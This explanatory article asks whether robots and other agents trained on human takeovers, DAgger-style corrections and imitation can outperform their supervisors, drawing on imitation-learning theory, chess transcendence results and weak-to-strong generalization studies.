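# Can an agent trained by human takeovers become better than its supervisor?

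## What is takeover-based training, and what counts as beating the supervisor?

In takeover-based training, the system being trained, called the agent, attempts a task while a supervisor watches. The agent might be a robot or a car, and the supervisor is usually a person but can be a program. When the agent goes wrong, the supervisor takes control, corrects the problem and hands control back. The agent then learns from a recording of what happened.

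Most papers on the subject call the takeover an "intervention", the agent a "learner" or "novice", and the supervisor an "expert". The word "expert" implies that the agent will never do the task better than the supervisor, which is no longer always true. By 2026, some robots trained partly on takeovers could plug in a cable faster than skilled human operators. How far an agent can surpass its supervisor, and how, depends on what information the training records and on what "better" means.

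### One training session

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, ran sessions of this kind with a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles on a simulated two-lane road. The agent first gained some competence by copying 10,000 recorded actions of a human driver. Then it drove while the driver watched, and the driver could take control by turning an auxiliary steering wheel. Once the driver had brought the car back to safety, they pressed a button to return control to the agent. After each round, the researchers retrained the agent on everything the driver had done so far. They ran five rounds, most of which added about 2,000 new actions.

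Newer systems keep this loop and shorten it. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, taught a two-armed robot to fold a towel, hang a towel, pack a chain into a box and insert a screwdriver bit into a holder. The operator takes over with a virtual-reality controller that moves the arms in small steps from their current position, then returns control without restarting the task. At each handover, the software clears any movements the agent had queued. Training runs in the background while the robot works. The system produces a new version of the agent after every five episodes that the operator has confirmed as successful, and the robot switches to it between episodes. The whole session takes less than an hour.

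Both teams tested the finished agent without takeovers. This matters for any claim about who is better, because a run that the supervisor rescued is weak evidence of what the agent can do alone. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, count such a run as assisted even if the agent completes the last stretch unaided. They also warn against treating fewer takeovers as progress, since failures may have risen at the same time.

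In a takeover, the supervisor has full control for some number of steps. Some supervisors nudge the robot instead. In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), a partial correction blends the robot's action with the supervisor's, and at a correction strength of 0.3 the recorded action is 70 per cent the robot's. Recorded nudges are therefore a poor guide to what the supervisor would have done alone.

### What the recording holds

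The corrective actions are the obvious part of the recording: what the supervisor did, and in which situations. Kelly and colleagues trained their agent on these and on the demonstrations it began with. (A demonstration is a recording of the supervisor doing the task from start to finish.)

The recording also shows when each takeover happened. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rally car that starts to skid off the track. The driver takes control, recovers the car and lets go. The agent learns from the recovery how to get out of a skid, and from the timing that being near the edge of the track was already bad.

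Most of the recording usually consists of stretches without a takeover. Many older methods discard these stretches, as Gu and colleagues point out, even though they contain the agent's own attempts and their results. Spencer and colleagues treat them as weak approval, because a supervisor who doesn't take over is signalling that the driving is good enough, not that it is the best possible.

Gao and colleagues recommend also logging the action the agent proposed alongside the action the robot carried out, what triggered each takeover, and how the episode ended. They add that the supervisor's purpose matters, because pulling an arm back to protect it teaches something different from showing it how to finish the job. *Training in Deployment* labels each action as human or machine, and explicitly states that the label records only the action's source, not its quality.

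### Policies, returns and copying

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The agent has one and so, in effect, does the supervisor. Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents improve a policy by trial and error, guided by a reward, which is a number that tells the agent how well things are going. The standard terms, as OpenAI's *Part 1* sets them out in an introduction to the field, are these:

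- The **return** is the total reward over an episode. Some versions discount later rewards, so that the same success counts for more when it comes sooner.
- The **action value**, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in situation s and following a given policy from then on.
- The **advantage** is Q(s, a) minus the return to expect from following that policy in s straight away. A positive advantage means the action improves on what the policy would have done.

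An action's value depends on who takes the actions that follow. For example, a bold move that is excellent when a skilled driver completes it can be terrible when a clumsy one does.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. In this field it is often a task reward, a signal of success that does not come from the supervisor's actions or takeovers. For example, a detector could report that a plug is fully in its socket, or a person could mark each finished episode as a success or a failure.

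Imitation learning doesn't need a reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning on recordings of the supervisor to predict what the supervisor did in each situation. The recordings cover only the situations the supervisor got into, so one mistake can put the agent somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduces DAgger, an algorithm that deals with this by letting the agent act. The supervisor then supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the agent reached, the agent retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. DAgger's guarantees are about how well the agent performs relative to the supervisor.

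People find DAgger awkward because they must give the right action for a car they are not fully steering. Kelly and colleagues argued that this spoils the labels, since a human driver relies on feeling the car respond. Their method, HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), lets the supervisor decide when to take over and gives them sole control until they hand it back. The agent learns to copy only what the supervisor does while in control. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger cover different situations, but all three train the agent to match the supervisor's actions.

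### Acting and judging

A supervisor decides when to take over and how to act once in control, and can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a passenger who can't drive a rally car can still see that it is leaving the track. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) models the two jobs separately, with one function for the probability that the supervisor steps in and a policy for what the supervisor does next. Acting skill is the return the supervisor gets when in control. Judging skill is how well the supervisor tells good agent behaviour from bad, as shown by when takeovers happen.

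The same team measured both jobs in a study where eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The 24 runs included about 40,000 steps under human control. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its action values to score what the people did. When people judged the agent, the value of its latest action was almost the same whether or not they took over. They took over after several steps in which progress had stalled or reversed, so the timing of a takeover points only loosely to the action that caused the trouble.

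On acting, the corrections scored below both the reference policy, as expected, and human demonstrations of the same tasks. People seem to act less skillfully when rescuing an agent mid-task than when starting from the beginning. The trained agent's final choices scored at least as well as the human corrections in the same situations, but this is limited evidence that it acts better. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to different strategies, such as gripping an object from the left or from the right, and scoring against a trained policy may penalize a good grip that the policy doesn't use. Corrections are probably even worse on hardware that is difficult to operate. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, assumes that takeovers will vary in quality because the robots are so hard to operate remotely.

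Supervisors can also misjudge when to take over. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) found that human supervisors often intervened late without being told to. Some did not react in time, while others saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Suppose a vehicle drifts off its path and the supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree. Even if the supervisor then steers perfectly, the agent will learn to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

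### What "better" can mean

The broadest measure is average return, which is only as informative as the reward behind it. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, average return equals the success rate, and slow successes count as much as quick ones. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a success after 66 steps gives a return of about 0.52 and a success after 146 steps about 0.23, so speed has a large effect on the measure.

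Those step counts come from an experiment in *RL Token* (2026), in which Xu, Springenberg and colleagues trained a robot to insert an Ethernet connector. They used reinforcement learning with optional human takeovers, and a person judged each attempt a success or failure. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), Physical Intelligence's own account of the work, reports that the trained robot's median attempt took 66 control steps, compared with 146 for human operators driving the robot by remote control and 228 for the robot before this training. Half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. Xu and colleagues also trained an agent with DAgger on the corrections alone. It reached a similar success rate but gained much less speed, which they attribute to the pace of the people it copied.

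An agent can also be better than its supervisor by making fewer slips. Even a person who knows exactly what to do sometimes makes mistakes in doing it, so an agent that did the same thing without those mistakes would perform better without knowing anything the supervisor doesn't.

Being better than the supervisor in every situation is a much stronger claim than being better on average. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) starts from the observation that an operator's confidence and skill vary from one situation to the next. An agent can therefore beat its supervisor overall and still be worse in some situations, which is where a takeover would help most.

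An agent can beat its supervisor at the controls without beating the same person working by hand. In most robot experiments the supervisor works through a headset, a controller or a pair of pedals, which makes them much less skilled. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026) timed the same two people doing jobs through a humanoid robot and by hand. Carrying a tool about four metres to a bin took 72 seconds through the robot and 4 by hand. Painting a sheet of paper took 149 seconds through the robot and 47 by hand, and one in five remote attempts failed.

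Remote control can worsen one measure of performance while improving another. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) reports that people moving an eye-surgery instrument through an input device took three times as long as they did by hand, but the instrument's path was about a quarter shorter.

The Ethernet robot's lead of a little over two to one is over a person using a remote control. The penalties above give reason to doubt that it would beat the same person plugging in the cable by hand, although they come from other robots and other tasks. For training, the remote-control comparison is still the relevant one, because the agent had to learn from remotely controlled actions.

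### The two-junction problem

A toy example illustrates these distinctions. An episode starts at junction A. Turning right ends it with a return of 5. Turning left leads to junction B, where the short road ends the episode with a return of 10 and the long road ends it with 4. The supervisor turns right at A and would take the long road if placed at B. The supervisor gets a return of 5, while the best policy turns left, takes the short road and gets 10.

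| Junction | Choice | Action value if the supervisor carries on | Action value if the best policy carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 5 | 5 |
| A | Left | 4 | 10 |
| B | Short road | 10 | 10 |
| B | Long road | 4 | 4 |

The supervisor's turn at A is sensible given the choice they would make at B. They would take the long road there, so going left at A would get them 4, and the left turn has an advantage of −1 under their own policy. Their mistake is at B, where the short road has an advantage of +6, but they never go to B and so don't discover this.

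Correcting only one of the two choices does not help either. An agent that turns left at A but still takes the long road earns 4, less than the supervisor's 5. An agent that would take the short road at B but still turns right at A also earns 5, even though it is at least as good as the supervisor in every situation and strictly better at B.

All of this describes how the supervisor acts. It doesn't specify when the supervisor would take over from an agent that turned left, or whether they would recognise the short road as better if they saw an agent take it.

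The supervisor turns right at A and takes the long road at B, so recordings of these choices contain neither half of the best route. Information about better behaviour would have to come from something other than the supervisor's actions.

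## Why does copying corrections tend to stop at the supervisor's level?

An agent trained by copying usually ends up somewhat worse than its supervisor, and most imitation theory is about narrowing that gap. The same mathematics shows what an agent would have to do to outperform the supervisor, and why copying trains it not to do that.

### How small errors grow

Ross and colleagues found that behaviour cloning's narrow recordings caused problems in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the agent learned to steer from a human player's laps on a track floating in space. More laps did not make it fall off less, because they were nearly all alike and taught it little about recovering from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the supervisor was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned agent often ended up right against an obstacle, where the program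 never was, and got stuck there.

A bound that two of the researchers had proved a year earlier puts a limit on the damage:

J(agent) ≤ J(supervisor) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of an episode, so lower is better, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. T is the number of steps. ε is the probability that the agent picks a different action from the supervisor, averaged over the situations the supervisor visits. T appears twice because the agent can slip at any of the T steps, and a slip can raise the cost of every step that remains. With 100 steps and one slip per thousand decisions, the extra cost could be as high as 10. With 200 steps it could be 40. In some problems, the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

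For DAgger, which also collects labels in the situations that the agent reaches by mistake, the bound is

J(agent) ≤ J(supervisor) + uTε_N + O(1)

N is the number of training rounds, which has to be roughly uT or more. ε_N is the error rate of the policy that best fits the supervisor's labels, averaged over the situations that came up across all N rounds. O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with T. The bound applies to the best policy produced during training.

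The symbol u is the most that one departure from the supervisor's action can add to the total cost if the supervisor acts from then on. If the supervisor can recover from any departure within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 2, the 100-step example gives 0.2 plus the constant. If a departure is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T. In the racing game, the DAgger agent no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds.

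*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that behaviour cloning can also achieve linear error growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the agent more heavily the less probable it considered the supervisor's action. The result assumes that the supervisor always does the same thing in the same situation, that the agent can represent the supervisor's policy, and that the agent uses the same parameters at every step. Under those conditions, no method that queries the supervisor during training can do better in general.

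Interaction helps under some conditions. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that labelling situations the agent reaches itself can beat cloning if supervision is measured per label instead of per episode, at least where mistakes are easy to recover from. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much data an agent needs to learn from a supervisor who sometimes acts at random and match what that supervisor would do without the randomness. From recordings alone, the amount grows exponentially with episode length once the supervisor takes about one random action per episode. It grows only polynomially if the agent can query the supervisor in situations it reaches itself.

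### Takeovers on a test car

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behaviour cloning on the driving task described earlier. All three started from the same cloned agent and received about the same number of new labels.

In simulation, HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than the others'. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the agent was in control more of the time. The researchers suspect that the labels got worse as the car responded less to the human's steering. They also tested each agent on a real car with five layouts of simulated obstacles. The cloned agent left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger agent did each once, and the HG-DAgger agent did neither. Kelly and colleagues treat these very small numbers as a reason for further testing, not as proof.

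The HG-DAgger paper reports, as a point in its agent's favour, that the agent's steering was 21 per cent closer to the human driver's than the DAgger agent's was. This is a sensible measure of imitation, but an agent that had found a better way to drive could score worse on it. The tests also include no score for the human driver, so they can't show whether any agent drove better than its supervisor.

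HG-DAgger used the timing of takeovers, though not to train the driving. The agent was a group of neural networks, and the researchers used the spread of their outputs as a measure of doubt. They set a threshold based on the level of doubt when the driver took over, using only the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the trained agent had about one collision per 1,650 metres when it started below the threshold, and about one per 130 metres when it started above it. The driver's judgement about when to take over therefore contained information about danger.

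DAgger's bound doesn't transfer directly to HG-DAgger, because ε_N covers all the situations the agent reaches, while HG-DAgger's driver supplies actions only during takeovers. If the driver doesn't notice a small mistake by the agent, the new data won't correct it.

### Where a gain has to come from

Both of the bounds above limit only how much worse than the supervisor the agent can be. An agent that did far better would also satisfy them, so they are not evidence that it can't surpass the supervisor.

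If the agent copies the supervisor perfectly in every situation it reaches, it takes the same actions, reaches the same situations and gets the same return. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a performance "ceiling" that remains even when imitation is perfect. More accurate copying brings the agent's return closer to the supervisor's, so an agent that happened to be better than its supervisor would lose its lead by copying perfectly.

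To see what a better agent must do, suppose that the agent acts for the first k steps of an episode and then the supervisor takes over for good. With k = 0 the result is the supervisor's return, and with k = T it is the agent's. Raising k by one gives the agent one more decision before the takeover. The agent makes that decision in a situation it reached by its own actions, and the supervisor handles everything afterwards. The change in return is therefore the advantage of the agent's action, measured by the supervisor's action values. Adding up the changes from k = 0 to k = T gives the performance difference lemma:

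return(agent) − return(supervisor) = E[A(s₁, a₁) + A(s₂, a₂) + … + A(s_T, a_T)]

Here s₁ to s_T are the situations that arise when the agent acts throughout, a₁ to a_T are the actions it takes in them, and E is the average over chance. A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in situation s under the supervisor's policy. The equation is exact and holds for any two policies. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002).

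In the two-junction problem, the best policy does the opposite of the supervisor at both junctions. Delaying the takeover one decision at a time gives:

| When the supervisor takes over | Route | Return | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Right at A | 5 | |
| After the agent's choice at A | Left, then the long road | 4 | −1 |
| Never | Left, then the short road | 10 | +6 |

The two changes are the advantages of the left turn and the short road. They add up to +5, the gain from 5 to 10.

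The lemma also shows how the one-sided bounds arise. Ross and colleagues use the same sum in their proof, written in costs, and replace each term with its worst case, u times the probability that the agent disagrees with the supervisor. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models*, derive a similar bound from the lemma using a general measure of the distance between the two policies. Both bounds count every disagreement as a potential loss and leave out any gains.

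The worst-case guarantee can be far below a policy's actual return. In the two-junction problem, the best policy disagrees with the supervisor at both of its decisions, so the error rate is 1 and T is 2. Each disagreement can lose at most 1, so u is 1. The calculation therefore guarantees a return of at least 5 − 2 = 3, but the policy gets 10.

When the agent does what the supervisor would do, the advantage is zero, or averages to zero if the supervisor chooses at random among several actions. So the agent can only do better than the supervisor by acting differently somewhere, and the advantages of those different actions must add up to a positive total. But copying treats such differences as errors and trains the agent to reduce them.

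Worse, the left turn at A, which leads towards the better route, looks like a mistake according to the supervisor's own values, so a supervisor who judged by those values would have good reason to take over there. DAgger would not fix this. An untrained agent might well turn left by accident and reach B, but the supervisor would label A with "right" and B with "long road". The agent could even take the short road by chance, but a pure copying method has no reward signal from which to learn that this went well. Further rounds of training would just make the agent more reliable at getting 5.

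### What puts the ceiling lower

In practice, many agents can't copy their supervisor perfectly however long they train. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) attributes this shortfall to three sources: imperfect optimization, too few demonstrations, and misspecification. Misspecification means that no policy available to the agent matches the supervisor's, and neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. Cheng and colleagues' version of the DAgger bound includes a term of this kind, which reflects the limits of the agent's policies. That term stays constant as the number of rounds N grows, while another part of the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln N)/N.

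One cause is that the agent's network is too small. On four simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues trained supervisors whose networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, then trained agents with between 2 and 64 units per layer. Both behaviour cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units, but returns fell as the agents' networks shrank.

The same team's method, OVI, performed much better. It also queries the supervisor, but it looks for a policy that does as well as the supervisor under any plausible set of action values, without trying to reproduce every action. In an artificial problem with many equally good policies, it soon matched the supervisor's return, while its behaviour continued to differ from the supervisor's as much as it had at the start. This fits the lemma, since a disagreement with an advantage of zero doesn't lower the return. OVI is still guaranteed only to come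 close to the supervisor's return.

Copying can be more damaging when the supervisor has information the agent lacks. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) built a nine-by-nine grid in which the agent starts at the centre and has 60 steps to find a target in one of the corners. The supervisor, a trained program, can see the target and goes straight to it. The agent can't, so situations that look identical to it come with contradictory labels. The supervisor also never demonstrates searching, which is the strategy the agent needs and has time for, since visiting all four corners takes at most 28 moves.

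In one task tested by Mammadov and colleagues, the supervisor succeeded every time and the DAgger agent succeeded 38 per cent of the time. In another, the supervisor could see all the neighbouring squares but the agent could see only the three in front of it, and DAgger succeeded 15 per cent of the time. Agents with the same restricted view that learned from a reward, without a supervisor, solved both tasks every time. The tasks were therefore solvable with the restricted view, and DAgger failed because it copied a supervisor who could see more. When the agents were given the supervisor's information, the copying methods matched or came close to the supervisor.

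Copying did better in a third task, collecting items, where DAgger reached 84 per cent and learning from reward alone reached 78. Mammadov and colleagues instead trained the supervisor to use only information that the agent could also recover, which brought the agents to between 98 and 100 per cent on all three tasks.

This is harder to do with a human supervisor. The agent in Kelly and colleagues' test car received seven numbers: its position across the road, heading and speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. The human driver could see the whole scene. The agent's body can also differ from the supervisor's, and copying the start of a manoeuvre has little value if the agent can't finish it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a robot that can bring a peg close to a hole but lacks the sense of touch that a person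 would use to insert it.

### A supervisor who improves

This limit can also rise during training if the supervisor improves. People get better at operating a robot with practice, and a planning program can improve as it gathers data. In *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent can learn to act like the supervisor at the end of training when most of its labels came from earlier, less skilled versions of that supervisor.

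They measured this by regret, which is the agent's total copying error over N rounds minus the error of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Their bound is

Regret(final supervisor) ≤ Regret(supervisors at the time) + 4δ(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)

The regret on the left uses the labels the final supervisor would have given, and the regret on the right uses the labels the agent received. δ is the largest possible distance between two actions. Each d is the average distance between one round's labels and those the final supervisor would have given in the same situations. If the supervisor's labeling converges, the later d's approach zero, and so does the penalty per round for learning from outdated labels.

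This guarantee concerns only agreement with the final supervisor, so it would hold even if the supervisor settled on bad habits. Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that good performance depends on the further assumption that the supervisor's labels improve.

In the experiments, the supervisor was PETS, a planning program that learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to choose actions. PETS learned this model from the agent's attempts, while the agent learned to copy PETS's choices. On simulated reaching and pushing tasks, the agent closely tracked the improving planner and outperformed several standard reinforcement learning methods. It also ran up to 80 times faster than the planner because it didn't have to plan. On a real surgical robot, the agent again kept up with the planner, although the gap took longer to close when the task involved two arms. By the end, the agent was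 about as good as the improved supervisor and far better than the supervisor had been at the start.

The researchers did not test a human who improves, but takeovers could plausibly help a person improve in the same way. In the two-junction problem, an agent that wanders left at A and then needs rescuing would bring the supervisor to B, where they never go on their own. If they tried the short road there and found that it was worth 10, they would also value the left turn at A at 10. They would then change both choices, and an agent that copied them would also get 10.

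## Can an agent that only copies still end up better than its source?

An agent that copies one supervisor exactly can't do better than that supervisor, but few agents copy exactly. An agent can leave out the supervisor's slips, draw on knowledge from earlier training, run the same movements faster, or combine the good parts of different recordings. Any of these can make it better than its source without a task reward. However, most of the evidence comes from complete games or full demonstrations. Takeovers are harder to learn from because they show the supervisor acting only where the agent had gone wrong, or where the supervisor thought it had.

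### Averaging out mistakes

A weak chess player may play reasonably well until one blunder, and different players blunder in different positions. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that copies many such players can play better than any of them. They trained models to predict the next character in text records of chess games from Lichess. The models saw the moves and each game's result, but no board, rules or player ratings. Each model learned only from players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

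Suppose k sources, f₁ to f_k, each supply an equal share of the examples in every position. A model that copies this mixture perfectly learns the average of their move probabilities:

f̄(move | position) = [f₁(move | position) + … + f_k(move | position)] / k

Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when the copy's average reward is higher than that of the best single source. The reward only measures performance, and the copy never trains on it. A copy that draws its moves at random from f̄ can't achieve transcendence, because its expected reward is the average of the sources' rewards, which can't be higher than the best source's reward.

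To do better, the copy has to depart from the probabilities it learned. Sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices. At temperature 1, the model uses the learned probabilities as they are. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the sources. Zhang and colleagues prove that a copy beats its best source at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always playing the most probable move would beat that source.

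The chess results fit the theory. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on games by players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both played at around a 1500 level. They exceeded their limits only at low temperatures. The model limited to players below 1500 did not exceed its limit. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its sources were too alike, since moves in common positions varied less in the games with higher limits. In their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one.

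They also used a measure based on the performance difference lemma to find where the gain came from. For each move the 1000-limited model made at low temperature, they sampled 100 moves from the same position at temperature 1 and compared the estimated chances of winning. The low-temperature moves were better by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the benefit came from avoiding blunders in a small number of positions.

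Copying has not produced master-level play in the same way. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer chess model, also trained by imitation, that reached a rating of 1837 and beat the 1500-limited model in 163 of 200 games, losing 7. Further training on individual elite players' games made it no stronger. The version that copied the grandmaster Wesley So reached 1910, hundreds of points below So himself.

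### When a majority is right

Three small cases show what the vote depends on.

| Source of the recordings | How often a copy that samples is right | How often a copy that takes the most common action is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three sources with independent errors, each right in 70% of situations | 70% | 78.4% |
| One source that is right 60% of the time and spreads its slips evenly over four wrong moves | 60% | 100% |
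| One source that makes the same mistake 60% of the time and is otherwise right | 40% | 0% |

In the first case, each source always does the same thing in a given situation, and there are two possible actions. All three sources are right in 0.7³ = 34.3 per cent of situations, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1 per cent. In the second case, each wrong move is chosen only 10 per cent of the time, so the right one easily wins the vote. In the third, the source is sometimes right, but voting makes the copy always wrong.

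Averaging keeps a supervisor's habits and removes their lapses, which is a problem when a lapse leads towards a better result. Suppose the supervisor in the two-junction problem accidentally makes the opposite choice 10 per cent of the time at each junction. A copy that reproduces these accidents earns 4.96 on average, and a copy that removes them earns 5. But the accidental left turns were the only recorded steps towards the route worth 10. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that their own result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond its human sources.

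Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied when a model can outperform the sources it copies, using simulated experts who wrote sentences about a fictional world. Each expert knew only a fifth of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer.

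Real people often share misconceptions, and then a majority vote fails. The model can still beat every source if each one mostly writes about what it knows. For two sources, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the copy can beat both only if

E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r_x(a) is the reward that source a gets in situation x, and g(a|x) is the probability that an example of x came from a. So the better source in a situation must tend to supply more of the examples of it. With enough simulated experts who kept to their own subjects, the model became almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts.

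### What takeovers do to the vote

Takeovers can meet that condition if several supervisors share the work and each steps in mainly where they are competent. But supervisors usually take over in response to the agent's behaviour, so they may have to act in situations they handle badly.

Training only on takeovers can also teach an agent the wrong action when its supervisor is usually right. Suppose an agent takes the right action ten times in the same situation. The supervisor lets it continue eight times, but twice takes over by mistake and takes the wrong one. The supervisor judged correctly 80 per cent of the time, yet the takeovers contain two examples of the wrong action and none of the right one. If only the takeovers are added to the agent's original demonstrations, it will learn the mistake unless those demonstrations cover the situation and outweigh the takeovers. Counting the eight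 uninterrupted attempts as weak approval, as Spencer and colleagues do, would restore the majority for the right action.

Takeovers also supply fewer independent votes than the number of recorded steps suggests, because one misjudgement at the start of a 50-step takeover can affect every step. Zhu and colleagues found that late reactions are common. These are a habit rather than a random slip, so more recordings won't average them out. Steering also has a problem that chess doesn't. If one supervisor swerves left around an obstacle and another swerves right, averaging their actions sends the agent straight into it.

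### Several imperfect supervisors

*MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent can learn from takeovers by several flawed supervisors and outperform them all. In simulation, a race car tried to overtake an opponent while five programs took turns supervising it. All five were versions of one race-winning program, altered to steer the wrong way with a probability of one half. As in HG-DAgger, the system recorded the supervisors' actions only during takeovers.

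Before training, the system cleaned up the recordings in two steps. A filter first removed dangerous driving, using the score

safety = h(next step) − (1 − γ) × h(this step)

where h measures clearance from an obstacle and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The score turns negative if the clearance shrinks by more than the fraction γ in a single step. When that happened, the system ended the attempt and also deleted the 70 steps before it, because the trouble had probably started earlier. The second step dealt with contradictory advice. Among situations with nearly identical laser scans, the system found the action with the best combined score for safety and speed, and used it to replace the others.

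The trained agent overtook its opponent in 78.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 70.6 per cent for the best supervisor and 64.9 per cent for the average one. It crashed in 21.2 per cent, against 29.1 per cent for the best supervisor. The supervisors tended to crash at different places on the track, so where one failed, the agent could copy another's good driving. The filter contributed more than the variety of supervisors did. The full method did about 45 per cent better than plain HG-DAgger, but only about 15 per cent better than HG-DAgger with the filter and a single supervisor. Performance peaked after around 300 training attempts and then declined, perhaps because bad recordings kept getting through the filter.

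The agent did better than every supervisor, but not by copying alone. The safety and speed scores contain information about good driving that did not come from the supervisors. Sun and colleagues point out that the scores aren't used as training feedback, as a reward would be, but they determine which actions the agent copies, so the method is close to using a task reward. The supervisors' faults were also artificial, and the published comparison is with the faulty programs, not with the intact one.

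Li, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed a method that observes several imperfect teachers and automatically selects the best behaviour to imitate, and applied it to simulated driving and drone racing. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* notes that a single supervisor's return is a natural benchmark for an agent to beat, but that there is no equivalent when several supervisors give conflicting advice. The best single supervisor is a modest target if each of them is good at a different part of the task.

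### Knowledge from earlier training

An agent may already know things its supervisor doesn't. Many agents begin with pretraining, in which they learn from large amounts of general data. The supervisor's labels may then only need to show the agent which of its abilities to use.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with OpenAI's language models. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

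PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, then PGR is 0.5. A positive PGR means the student scored higher than its supervisor.

Students did so in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors. It was usually about 0.1 when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues also changed the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the gap between supervisor and student was largest.

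The student gains because it fails to copy the supervisor's errors, and more training can erase that gain. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on the labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. In practice, some students improved and then got worse within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point raised PGR by 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that point required the correct answers.

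Later theory explains some of this. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that earlier explanations each give the student a structural advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger constraints on what it can learn, or an early end to training. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse image-style networks and find that, with abundant data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if trained too long. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tie the student's expected gain to how much its predictions differ from the supervisor's. They also find that more decisive predictions can help, much as a low temperature does in chess.

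The gain can be large. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) identify a case in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's, so if the supervisor's error falls to a tenth of its former size, the student's falls to a hundredth. They study a simplified kind of network, and they find smaller gains or none for other targets and stopping times.

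In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a model to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. However, they had unlimited use of a service that scored their predictions against the correct answers, so the search for a method relied on those answers even though the student model trained without them. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on a production-scale model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

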